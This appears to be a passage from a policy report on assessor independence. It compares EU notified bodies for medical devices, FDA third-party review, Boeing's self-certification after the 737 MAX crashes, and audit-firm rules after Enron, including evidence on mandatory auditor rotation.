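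Osborne Clarke reports that notified bodies would have to charge microenterprises at least 50% less and other smaller firms at least 25% less. The 50% discount would also apply to orphan devices, which treat rare conditions. Smaller firms could put off payment until the notified body had finished the assessment. A notified body that refused a certificate would then have to collect its fee from the client it had turned down, although the contract would still oblige the client to pay.

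The Commission's power to set fees would move one of the six decisions from the market to a public authority. If the Commission fixed fees closely, a manufacturer could no longer bargain over them or reward a lenient notified body with a higher one. But the manufacturer would still choose the notified body, so notified bodies could compete on leniency instead of price, as New York's garages did.

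Another change would make the authority that supervises a notified body act as an ombudsperson in disputes between that body and a manufacturer. This could protect a small company from unreasonable demands or delay. However, manufacturers have reason to complain about strict assessments but not lenient ones, so an authority that judged notified bodies by the number of disputes would penalise the careful ones.

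### Notified bodies and manufacturers disagree

Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, welcomes digital files and earlier discussions with manufacturers. But it warns that the cuts to audits, file checks and renewals would reduce scrutiny below its level under the old directives. The comparison makes some sense because the directives still applied in 2013, when the Commission responded to the PIP scandal by recommending unannounced audits at least once every three years.

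Team-NB also disputes the expected savings. The Commission estimated that changes to conformity assessment would save €2.1 billion a year, while 50 notified bodies earned €475 million in 2024. Those earnings were about 0.28% of Europe's €170 billion medical technology market and averaged €9.5 million per body. The comparison would disprove the estimate only if all the savings were meant to come from notified bodies' fees. Manufacturers also pay their own staff to prepare files and host auditors, and those costs don't appear in notified bodies' accounts.

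The compulsory discounts worry notified bodies because a small manufacturer's device takes as much work to assess as a large one's, and sometimes more if the company is inexperienced. Many notified bodies are small businesses themselves. By Team-NB's count, more than half of the micro and small manufacturers that sell devices in the EU are based outside it, so the discounts would also help foreign competitors of the European firms they are meant to support.

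Notified bodies have a financial interest in stricter rules, since fewer audits and lower fees mean less income. When the law requires an audit, every notified body must charge for it, and none loses clients by insisting on it. If the law leaves the audit to each body's judgement, a body that asks for fewer visits becomes more attractive to manufacturers. The same applies to remote audits and longer intervals between visits, both of which the proposal would leave partly to the notified body.

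Manufacturers argue that the present system is slow and that two notified bodies can treat the same device differently. MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026), a statement from their trade association, welcomed the time limits but called the broader revision the "ultimate priority". Smaller companies are the most exposed to these problems because they can't spread the costs over as many products as a large company can, which may lead them to withdraw a device or delay its launch.

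The Commission's call for evidence drew broad support for simpler rules, but 260 of the 427 replies came from companies and business associations, which would benefit from them. Notified bodies sent five replies and consumer organisations one. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it regarded the changes as targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. It estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year, but the estimate does not show how many unsafe devices the current audits catch, which is needed to judge whether a two-year interval is safe.

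### Where the proposal stands

National governments share some of the notified bodies' doubts. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, records general support for closer supervision of notified bodies. But several governments questioned what the joint teams would cost and how those teams would divide work with national authorities. Several also feared that the discounts could endanger notified bodies' finances, and questioned the Commission's power to set fees. Others were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

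The member of the European Parliament in charge of the file published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reported. The committee wants the 50% discount for micro and small companies to apply to orphan and children's devices. It also wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states, before they ask for new documents.

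The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and could then begin negotiations with the Council. None of the institutions has proposed taking the choice of notified body away from the manufacturer.

### Private review with a public decision in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers use private reviewers, but gives those reviewers much less power. Under its third-party review programme, which dates from the late 1990s, the FDA accredits organisations to review certain low- and moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses a reviewer and pays it a negotiated fee instead of the FDA's user fee. The reviewer examines the application and sends its file and a recommendation to the FDA, which decides whether the device may go on sale.

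The American reviewer has much the same financial reason to please its client as a European notified body. But the FDA can ask further questions or reject the recommendation before any patient receives the device, and a reviewer that often submits weak reports risks its accreditation. A manufacturer also gains less from finding a lenient reviewer, because the FDA makes the final decision. The drawback is that the FDA must keep enough expert staff to judge the reviewers' work. The programme also leaves the riskiest devices to the agency itself, whereas in Europe notified bodies certify those devices too.

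## Delegating certification to the manufacturer's own staff: aviation in the United States

In US aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the certifying. A Boeing engineer can approve part of a Boeing design on behalf of the FAA, and a Boeing inspector can declare a new Boeing jet safe to fly. Boeing pays both and decides whom to promote. Because these employees have a single employer, a dispute with it can put their whole income at risk, whereas a notified body that loses one manufacturer still has its other clients.

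### From individual designees to a company unit

Congress first allowed federal officials to delegate certification work in the 1920s, and for decades they delegated it to individuals. The FAA appointed engineers and inspectors as its designees and dealt with them directly. Many were on a manufacturer's payroll, but the FAA chose them and could end their appointments.

A 2005 rule allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to a whole company, which carries it out through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 expert panel report. The FAA approved the unit's procedures manual and supervised the unit as a whole, but Boeing selected and managed its members. The FAA no longer chose the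 people doing the work and had much less day-to-day contact with them.

Legal duties partly make up for this. While performing a delegated task, a unit member is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give members enough authority to do the work and protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

### What a unit member may approve

An airliner needs approval at three points. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. Unit members can approve details of a design, witness tests, check that parts match the drawings and judge whether a part that departs from the design is acceptable. They also inspect finished aircraft and issue the airworthiness certificates, the last step before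 delivery, if the FAA has delegated that task to them.

The FAA issues the type certificate itself. It also decides which parts of a project to delegate, audits the unit and can take tasks back. It has recently kept more of the difficult design work. In August 2026 it approved the 737 MAX-7, the smallest version of the MAX, after a review that took almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety, human factors and crew alerts.

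### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA at first kept most of the MAX certification plans for its own engineers, but by late 2016 it had delegated the great majority to Boeing's unit, including the work on MCAS. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers later said they hadn't known about the change.

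According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, several unit members knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these members had told the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of unit members. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

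The survey asked about pressure in general, so this evidence doesn't establish that anyone approved MCAS against their own judgement. It does show how much the FAA depended on Boeing's employees for information. Once the agency had delegated a plan, it relied on someone inside the company to notice and report any important change. A designee who worked directly with FAA engineers could have reported a change more easily, though Boeing would have paid that designee too.

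The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 report that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent (quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*).

### Pressure at the South Carolina factory

The clearest early account of pressure concerns Boeing's plant in South Carolina. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two fines totalling $1.25 million. It alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019 employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA management. It also alleged that managers outside the unit had pressured or interfered with members in 2018 and 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020.

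At least four Boeing managers pressured inspectors, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). The FAA said they pushed inspectors to examine an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). When a unit manager reported the pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion. Boeing replied that it would not tolerate undue pressure of any type.

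The FAA found that the unit members had nonetheless made sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. This is evidence that employees can resist pressure from their employer. But it comes only from cases that reached the FAA, and a member who gave in to a manager would have had less reason to report the pressure, so members may resist less often than these cases suggest.

### What Congress changed in 2020

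The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA back some control over who is selected. Since January 2022, a company that wants to add a unit member for design work must send the FAA an application with proof of the person's qualifications. The FAA then has 30 days to accept or reject it, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, a summary of the law. The company still nominates the person, so the FAA can reject candidates but not choose among them. Approval at appointment also does not protect unit members from later pressure by managers.

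The Act bans supervisors at a company that makes airliners from interfering with a unit member's work, and those who do so face a civil penalty, according to CounselStack's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. The definition of interference in FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also covers ordinary company duties that conflict with the delegated work. The ban clearly covers a manager who shouts at an inspector, but it may not cover quieter pressure, such as giving the inspector a smaller raise.

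The Act also provided for direct contact between unit members and FAA staff, so that a member could raise a doubt without going through a Boeing manager. The FAA was slow to implement the rules. It issued a notice on interference in September 2022 and new procedures to encourage open communication in September 2023, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the transportation department's Office of Inspector General.

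Another provision requires the FAA to review and verify the assumptions about human behaviour behind a safety-critical design feature before it delegates the related certification tasks. Senator Maria Cantwell describes this requirement in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The requirement addresses the ten-second reaction in the MAX simulator more directly than the ban on interference does, because the FAA no longer has to wait for an employee to speak up.

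Finally, Congress wanted outside experts to examine how well the system worked at companies that build airliners. The Act, as reproduced by CounselStack, gave the FAA 30 days from enactment to convene them. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late.

### What the expert panel heard

Boeing was the only company within the panel's remit. Panel members read more than 4,000 pages of its documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA staff. Some Boeing interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report, which the FAA received in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, many of them on Boeing's general safety culture.

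Boeing had already tried to protect its unit by separating the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units in 2021. In 2022 it gave members an ombudsperson who could advise them on concerns about their work. The panel thought these changes left fewer opportunities for interference, but it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed. Some members reported that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

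The reorganisation was also only partly carried out. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Company supervisors, who influenced the engineers' pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audits of the engineers' work for the FAA. Anyone whose career depends on the firm they assess, including an evaluator embedded in an AI company, can feel this kind of pressure without being threatened.

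Employees had several ways to report a concern but did not trust them all. Many doubted that Boeing's online reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. But managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command.

FAA managers could also weaken the unit. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with the agency's management that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. A member who resisted pressure from Boeing could therefore still be overruled by FAA managers. The panel also heard that FAA staff sometimes asked members for information about Boeing outside their delegated work, which put the members in an awkward position with their employer.

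The panel's evidence shows more about how pressure works than about how common it is. Its assessment was mainly qualitative, and the report doesn't estimate how many approvals changed because of pressure. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms had worked, but Boeing supplied none. The panel concluded that the company wasn't actively monitoring the reforms.

### Complaints that stayed open for more than a year

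In an October 2024 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average, and two had been open for over two years.

Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Boeing originally took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After updating its procedures manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but it left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's own investigation, so the FAA had to request them in writing and wait. The FAA also added a second layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended the time allowed for its internal review from 30 days to 75.

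A unit member who complains may therefore have to keep working near the accused manager for a year or more before the FAA decides. The delay weakens the ban on interference, since members who see colleagues wait so long have less reason to complain. It also makes the number of complaints hard to interpret. Thirty-four allegations among more than 1,000 people could mean that pressure is rare or that few people report it.

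Pressure continued after the reforms, as a case from the following year shows. The FAA (2025) proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured a member to sign off a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the member had judged that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The total also covered hundreds of violations of the factories' quality system. The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority, so the law limits how much such fines can deter a company of Boeing's size.

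### Giving the certificates back to Boeing

By then, the FAA had taken away some of the unit's work that was most exposed to undue pressure. From November 2019, only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and from February 2022 the same applied to the 787. FAA managers told DOT OIG that unit members were most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate. The rule on FAA approval also doesn't apply to members who do these inspections, since it covers design work.

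Boeing had been able to submit an aircraft to a unit member at any time, even if the delivery schedule left too little time to inspect it properly. When the FAA took over the inspections, it required Boeing to schedule them in advance. This requirement reduced the pressure without changing the inspectors' independence, and the FAA could require the same notice for inspections by Boeing's own staff.

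In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue certificates again. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. DOT OIG analysed the same official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per final inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly three over the whole period. For the 787, the FAA had carried out only three inspections, too few to show a trend. The managers who made the request also didn't know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of undue pressure.

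In January 2024, before senior officials had decided, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing workers had opened the panel at the factory for a repair, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed that retaining bolts were missing from three visible places. DOT OIG urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for any return of authority, which the FAA had been unable to produce when the auditors asked. The FAA accepted the recommendation and promised to act on it by 30 September 2025.

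Boeing's wider authorisation (ODA) came up for renewal first. In May 2022 the FAA extended it for three years instead of the usual five. The official in charge wrote that the agency would review interference, independence, corrective actions, self-audits, updates to the procedures manual and the company's safety management system. He expected confirmation before the next renewal that Boeing had made the improvements. In an April 2025 letter, available on the Senate Commerce Committee's site, Senator Cantwell asked the FAA to explain whether Boeing had met these conditions. The FAA renewed the ODA for another three years from 1 June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

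The FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) based this decision on a review of production quality and said that its inspectors would also monitor whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It said that findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

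The alternating weeks were a sensible test. If unit members had overlooked defects that FAA inspectors would have caught, Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings. The similar results therefore suggest that the members were about as strict as the FAA. But the announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have missed. Boeing and its employees also knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of results, which gave them a reason to be careful.

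The comparison ended when Boeing regained full authority to certify its own jets, just as commercial pressure was growing. The FAA had raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthiness*). The agency will continue to inspect and audit the factories and to assess Boeing's safety management and culture. It could also keep issuing certificates itself during a few randomly chosen weeks, which would show whether Boeing's unit remained as strict after the trial.

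### The case for delegation

The usual argument for delegation is expertise. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft in more detail than any official could, and the FAA would have to recruit many of them, or people like them, to do the work itself. The expert panel found that both the FAA's Boeing oversight staff and Boeing's own unit were already short of experience. The FAA was struggling to keep experienced staff, and senior engineers in Boeing's unit had left or retired during the pandemic and been replaced by less experienced people. The MAX case shows that expertise inside the company helps the regulator only if employees pass on what they know.

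The workload argument is stronger. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. The FAA carried out over 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in three years, far more than its minimum of 54, yet DOT OIG found that FAA inspectors seldom worked outside the weekday first shift. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 non-compliance cases in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Without information from inside the company, the FAA would probably have missed many of them.

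Replacing Boeing's inspectors with government ones did not prevent the Alaska Airlines accident. Boeing delivered that aircraft in October 2023, when only the FAA could issue a MAX its airworthiness certificate. MPR News (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses at Boeing and ineffective FAA inspections and audits. An inspection of a finished aircraft can easily miss a problem with bolts hidden behind a cabin wall. This supports the FAA's claim that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production, but it does not address the concern about pressure on the unit members who now sign the final certificate.

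A manufacturer also has strong reasons to build safe aircraft. Reworking 787s with manufacturing problems cost Boeing more than $5.8 billion, far more than any fine the FAA has proposed. Even so, Boeing's chief financial officer admitted after the Alaska Airlines accident that for years the company had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over doing the work properly. A company loses money on a late delivery right away but may not pay for a defect until years later, when the manager who pushed for the delivery has moved on.

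Defenders can also point out that airline travel became much safer over the decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the certification, so delegation is clearly compatible with very safe flying. But better engines, navigation and pilot training also contributed to the improvement, and accidents are too rare to reveal quickly that an assessor has become lenient. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and the aircraft flew for more than a year before the first crash.

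## Limiting the auditor's ties and tenure: audit committees, banned services and rotation

Companies in the United States and Europe still choose and pay their auditors, but the law now regulates who in the company makes the choice and what other services the auditor may sell it. The European Union also limits how long a company may keep the same audit firm. Most of the American rules followed the collapse of Enron in 2001, and most of the European ones followed the financial crisis of 2008.

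### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, according to a July 2002 U.S. Senate subcommittee report on Enron's board. Andersen also carried out internal audits, the checks that a company makes on itself, and Enron called the combination of internal and external audits "an integrated audit". Andersen was paid $5.7 million to advise Enron on deals with LJM and Chewco, partnerships that helped Enron hide its true finances. It then audited the accounts in which the deals appeared.

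In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, knowing that Enron's chief financial officer was making money from one of the partnerships. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable, according to Fox News (2015). In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from overseeing the Enron work.

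Bass's removal is stronger evidence of client influence than the fees are, because it shows that Enron could affect who at Andersen judged its accounts. The fees alone don't prove that Andersen yielded to Enron for money. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that it was too early to judge whether the fees had influenced the auditors.

Enron already had an audit committee, which formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year. Its chairman of more than ten years rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings, and none of the members whom Senate investigators interviewed had ever telephoned the auditors. Andersen had regular chances to speak to the committee without managers present, but it never passed on the doubts its staff were discussing. When a senator asked the chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to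 management, he said no and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in July 2002, gives the audit committee power over the auditor's appointment and pay. Every committee member must be independent of the company, so members may be paid as directors but may not accept consulting or advisory fees from it. Most of Enron's outside directors had financial ties to the company. In 2000, one received $493,914 for consulting and another received $72,000. The Act would have barred both from the audit committee.

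Section 201 bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. A textbook on Pressbooks lists bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, internal audit, personnel management, investment services and legal work. The audit committee must approve most other services in advance. The ban prevents auditors from checking their own work and reduces what they lose if the client dismisses them. If the assessor in the earlier invented example also made $0.3m a year from consulting for the same client, an adverse report with eight years left would cost it $1.28m instead of $0.64m. But the ban doesn't cover the audit fee, which at Enron was $25 million a year.

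Section 206 of the Act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Otherwise, auditors might be lenient with a company that could soon hire them.

When an auditor leaves, an older SEC rule requires the company to announce it within four business days. The company must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements over accounting or the audit in the last two financial years. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account. A company therefore can't quietly dismiss an auditor for objecting. But it doesn't have to explain why it dismissed the auditor, and it has nothing to announce if the auditor gives in to a threat of dismissal and stays.

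### Why an audit committee is still part of the client

The company pays the members of its audit committee, and they answer to its shareholders. They have good reason to want problems found early, while managers can still fix them quietly, but less reason to want an adverse report, which can lower the share price and lead to lawsuits against them as directors.

The independence rule doesn't remove this interest, because it exempts directors' pay. Enron's directors received about $350,000 a year, much of it in stock options, so they gained when the share price rose. The Act would not have stopped a company from paying its audit committee members in a similar way.

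Committees also depend on managers for information. The finance department works with the auditor for much of the year, while the committee meets a few times and hears mostly what managers and auditors have agreed to present. If managers complain that an auditor is slow or unreasonable, the committee may struggle to tell whether the auditor is incompetent or merely strict.

Even a diligent committee represents only some of the people who rely on an audit. In Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets, auditors violated independence less often when investors rather than managers could hire and fire them. But a shareholder who plans to sell soon gains from overstated profits, at the buyer's expense. Lenders and employees also rely on the accounts but have no vote on the auditor.

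### The European Union's rules on selection and fees

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) applies to listed companies, banks and insurers. Its preamble cites the risk of conflicts of interest from "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor". The regulation keeps that system but adds limits.

A company must hold a tender to appoint a new auditor, and its audit committee is responsible for the tender. The committee recommends at least two firms to the board and explains which one it prefers and why. The shareholders then vote. If the board proposes a different firm from the one the committee prefers, it must explain why, and that firm must have taken part in the tender. The company may not exclude small audit firms from bidding, and it must consider any published inspection findings about the bidders. Smaller listed companies don't have to hold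 a tender.

A few clients cannot freely choose their auditor. In some member states, cooperatives and savings banks must use the non-profit audit association they belong to, and the regulation lets those states exempt them from its rules.

Auditors' fees may not depend on the result of the audit. An auditor may sell its client any service that is not on the banned list, but after three years, fees for these services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Based on Enron's audit fee for 2000, the cap would have been about $17.5 million, and the regulation would have banned much of the non-audit work outright.

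The regulation also limits an auditor's financial dependence on one client. If a client provides more than 15% of the auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee. The committee then considers whether a second auditor should review the work before the first issues its report. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue for up to two more years.

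Andersen would have passed this test easily, since Enron provided less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. The test can catch a small firm with one big client, but not a partner or local office whose success depends on a single account, the danger Moore and colleagues described. It also relies on the client's own committee to judge whether the auditor has become too dependent on the client.

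European law protects a sitting auditor better than American law does. In Europe, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a disagreement about accounting. But unless the company's country requires a longer term, the first appointment can be as short as one year, and the company may then decline to renew it.

### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Rotation can apply to the partner who leads the audit or to the whole audit firm. When only the partner changes, the new partner inherits the old files and most of the team. That preserves knowledge of the client, but the new partner may hesitate to expose a colleague's mistake. Auditors from a new firm have no such loyalty, but they must learn about the client almost from the beginning.

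The United States requires only partner rotation. The European Union requires both kinds.

| Limit | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Five years, then five away | Seven years, then three away |
| Audit firm | None | Ten years, then four away |
| Extension for the audit firm | Not needed | Up to 20 years after a new tender, or 24 with a joint audit, if the member state allows it |
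| Services outside the banned list | Audit committee approves them | Audit committee approves them; fees capped at 70% of the audit fee |
| Dependence on one client | No fixed percentage | Review above 15% of the auditor's fees |

The European limit on an audit firm's tenure is ten years, but a member state may let the firm stay for another ten if it wins a tender at year ten. A state may also set a shorter limit. In exceptional cases, the national authority can add two years after the normal limit or the extension.

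Some rules prevent firms from evading the limit on tenure. If an auditor leaves and returns within four years, its earlier years still count, according to *Guidelines on the duration of the audit engagement* from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit overseers. The years served by a firm the auditor has acquired also count. The departing auditor must give its successor access to its detailed reports to the audit committee from previous years, which should reduce the loss of knowledge.

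### How a term limit changes the incentive

In the invented example, the client brings its assessor a profit of $0.3m a year, and an adverse report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points. With two years left, the remaining profits are worth

$0.3m × (1 − 1.10⁻²) ÷ 0.10 ≈ $0.52m today.

An adverse report now costs the assessor 0.40 × $0.52m ≈ $0.21m. A false pass still has an expected cost of $0.25m, so the assessor loses less by reporting honestly. With three years left, as in the earlier calculation, a false pass costs less than an adverse report.

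On these numbers, an auditor with a ten-year limit has a financial reason to be honest only in the last three years. If a new tender extends the limit to twenty years, the auditor still has that reason only in the last three, so the share of its tenure in which the limit encourages honesty falls from 30% to 15%.

An approaching change of firm may also raise the chance of detection, because a competitor will soon examine the same accounts. With five years left, the false pass in the example is no longer profitable if the chance of detection rises from 5% to just over 9%. The PCAOB relied on this argument when it considered firm rotation in 2011. Its paper quoted the view that Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a rival was taking over in 1997.

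Partner rotation affects the audit firm's incentive less. A partner with one year left has little personal income at stake in that client, but the firm still expects to keep the client. The firm also decides the partner's pay and next assignment.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the assessor has already found the fault. A new auditor, however honest, may miss it while still learning the client's business, and investors are then no better protected than if the auditor had found the fault and hidden it.

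Rotation also brings back low-balling with every change of firm, and the new firm has only a limited number of years to recover its loss. A firm that bids too low may do less work in the first year to save money, when it most needs to learn about the client.

A departing auditor may still want future work from the client. Once its term ends, it can sell the company the consulting services that the law barred it from selling while it was the auditor, and it can hope to return to the audit after four years. The assessor in the example earns nothing from the client after its term ends, so it is more independent in its last years than a real firm might be.

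Most importantly, the client still chooses the next auditor under mandatory rotation. If three out of ten auditors are lenient, a company that must replace one of them can choose another. Rotation can also make this choice look routine, because investors may suspect opinion shopping when a company dismisses its auditor after two years but are unlikely to when the law requires the change.

### Italy's long experience

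Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, and the rule covered all listed companies by the mid-1980s. Until 2006, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for nine years in total. Most companies kept the same auditor for all nine. The auditor's incentive to please the client should have been weakest in the last three-year term, because it could not win another renewal.

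Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, tested this on 1,184 yearly observations of 171 Italian companies between 1985 and 2004. They could not observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs that companies had overstated their profits. A company can do this by counting doubtful customer debts or unsold stock at full value, which inflates working capital. Suppose a company has €20m of working capital on sales of €100m, and its sales rise to €110m. At the same ratio, it would need €22m of working capital. If it reports €25m, the extra €3m is abnormal.

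Abnormal working capital was lower by 1.2% of sales in the auditor's third term than in its first. Cameran and her co-authors interpret this as stricter auditing. The result fits the invented calculation well, but auditors might also have become stricter because they knew their clients better after six years. The simple averages for the first and second terms did not differ significantly, which is some evidence that learning isn't the whole explanation, since auditors should learn most at the start. But the difference between the second and third terms was only marginally significant, and only on one measure.

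Italian disciplinary records suggest that auditors do weaker work when they are new to a client. Of the partners whom Italy's stock market regulator suspended between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in the first three years of an engagement, while such years made up 39% of the observations in the study's sample. The regulator may have been more likely to notice bad work after a change of auditor, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a new firm is immediately better.

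Cameran, Marra and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, also examined Italy and concluded against mandatory rotation. Departing auditors did not reduce their effort, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year. New auditors discounted their first-year fees, then more than recovered the discount by charging abnormally high fees. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a change of audit firm than in later years.

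Both studies found that audits look better late in an auditor's term. They draw different conclusions about rotation, because a term limit means that auditors are inexperienced in their first years as well as independent in their last. Neither study could compare Italy with an otherwise identical country where auditors stayed indefinitely.

### Separating the effects of partner and firm

From 2006, Italian companies had to change their lead partner after six years and their audit firm after nine. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) studied how each change affected audit quality at 227 companies between 2006 and 2012 (1,100 yearly observations). Only the partner changed in 74 cases, and both the partner and the firm changed in 76. Because a new firm always brings a new partner, they measured the effect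 of changing the firm beyond that of changing the partner.

Changing the audit firm brought no measurable improvement. A change of partner was associated with a reduction of 26% to 36% in three measures of suspicious accounting. Share prices also followed reported earnings more closely after a change of partner, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. They followed earnings less closely after a change of firm. The result on investors' trust disappeared when Horton and colleagues compared only the year of the change with the year before.

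These results seem to favour the American rule, but Horton and colleagues suggest that partner rotation might work in Italy only because companies must also change audit firms. A partner may work more carefully, and a new partner may correct a predecessor's errors more readily, if both know that a rival firm will eventually see the files. Research in the United States, where companies don't have to change audit firms, gives this some support. A study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz found little sign that a new partner improved audits, and departing partners spent fewer hours on the client in their last two years. But another study found that companies corrected their past accounts more often after a change of partner, as one would expect if new partners noticed old mistakes. Italy had no period with partner rotation alone, so its data can't settle the question.

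### Evidence from other countries

Spain and the United States provide only limited evidence on the effects of mandatory rotation. Spain introduced audit firm rotation in 1989 but dropped the rule before any company had to change its auditor, so a study that found no difference in Spanish audits before and after the repeal tested only the effect of expecting rotation. In the United States, all of Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor when the firm collapsed in 2002, but researchers disagree about whether their audits improved. The new auditors also had a special reason to be careful, because former Andersen clients carried a higher risk of lawsuits.

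American companies with new auditors have had more accounting fraud and fewer warnings before bankruptcy. Opponents of rotation often cite such findings, but these companies changed auditors voluntarily. Companies in trouble are more likely to change auditors, so the trouble may explain both the change and the poor results.

Since 2016, the European Union's rule has provided a much larger test. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 yearly observations of companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. The study compared the key audit matters, the areas the auditor considered most significant in the audit, across successive audit reports. These changed considerably when a new firm took over but only slightly when a new partner did. A new firm seems to look at the accounts afresh, but these changes do not show whether it finds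 more errors, since a different list of concerns can be better or worse than the old one.

Early Dutch experience suggests that a new audit firm may at first find fewer problems. Among Dutch listed companies between 2012 and 2016, errors were more likely in first-year audits, and large discounts for prestigious clients may have made this worse. Even so, firm rotation became popular in the Netherlands, including among auditors, many of whom had opposed it.

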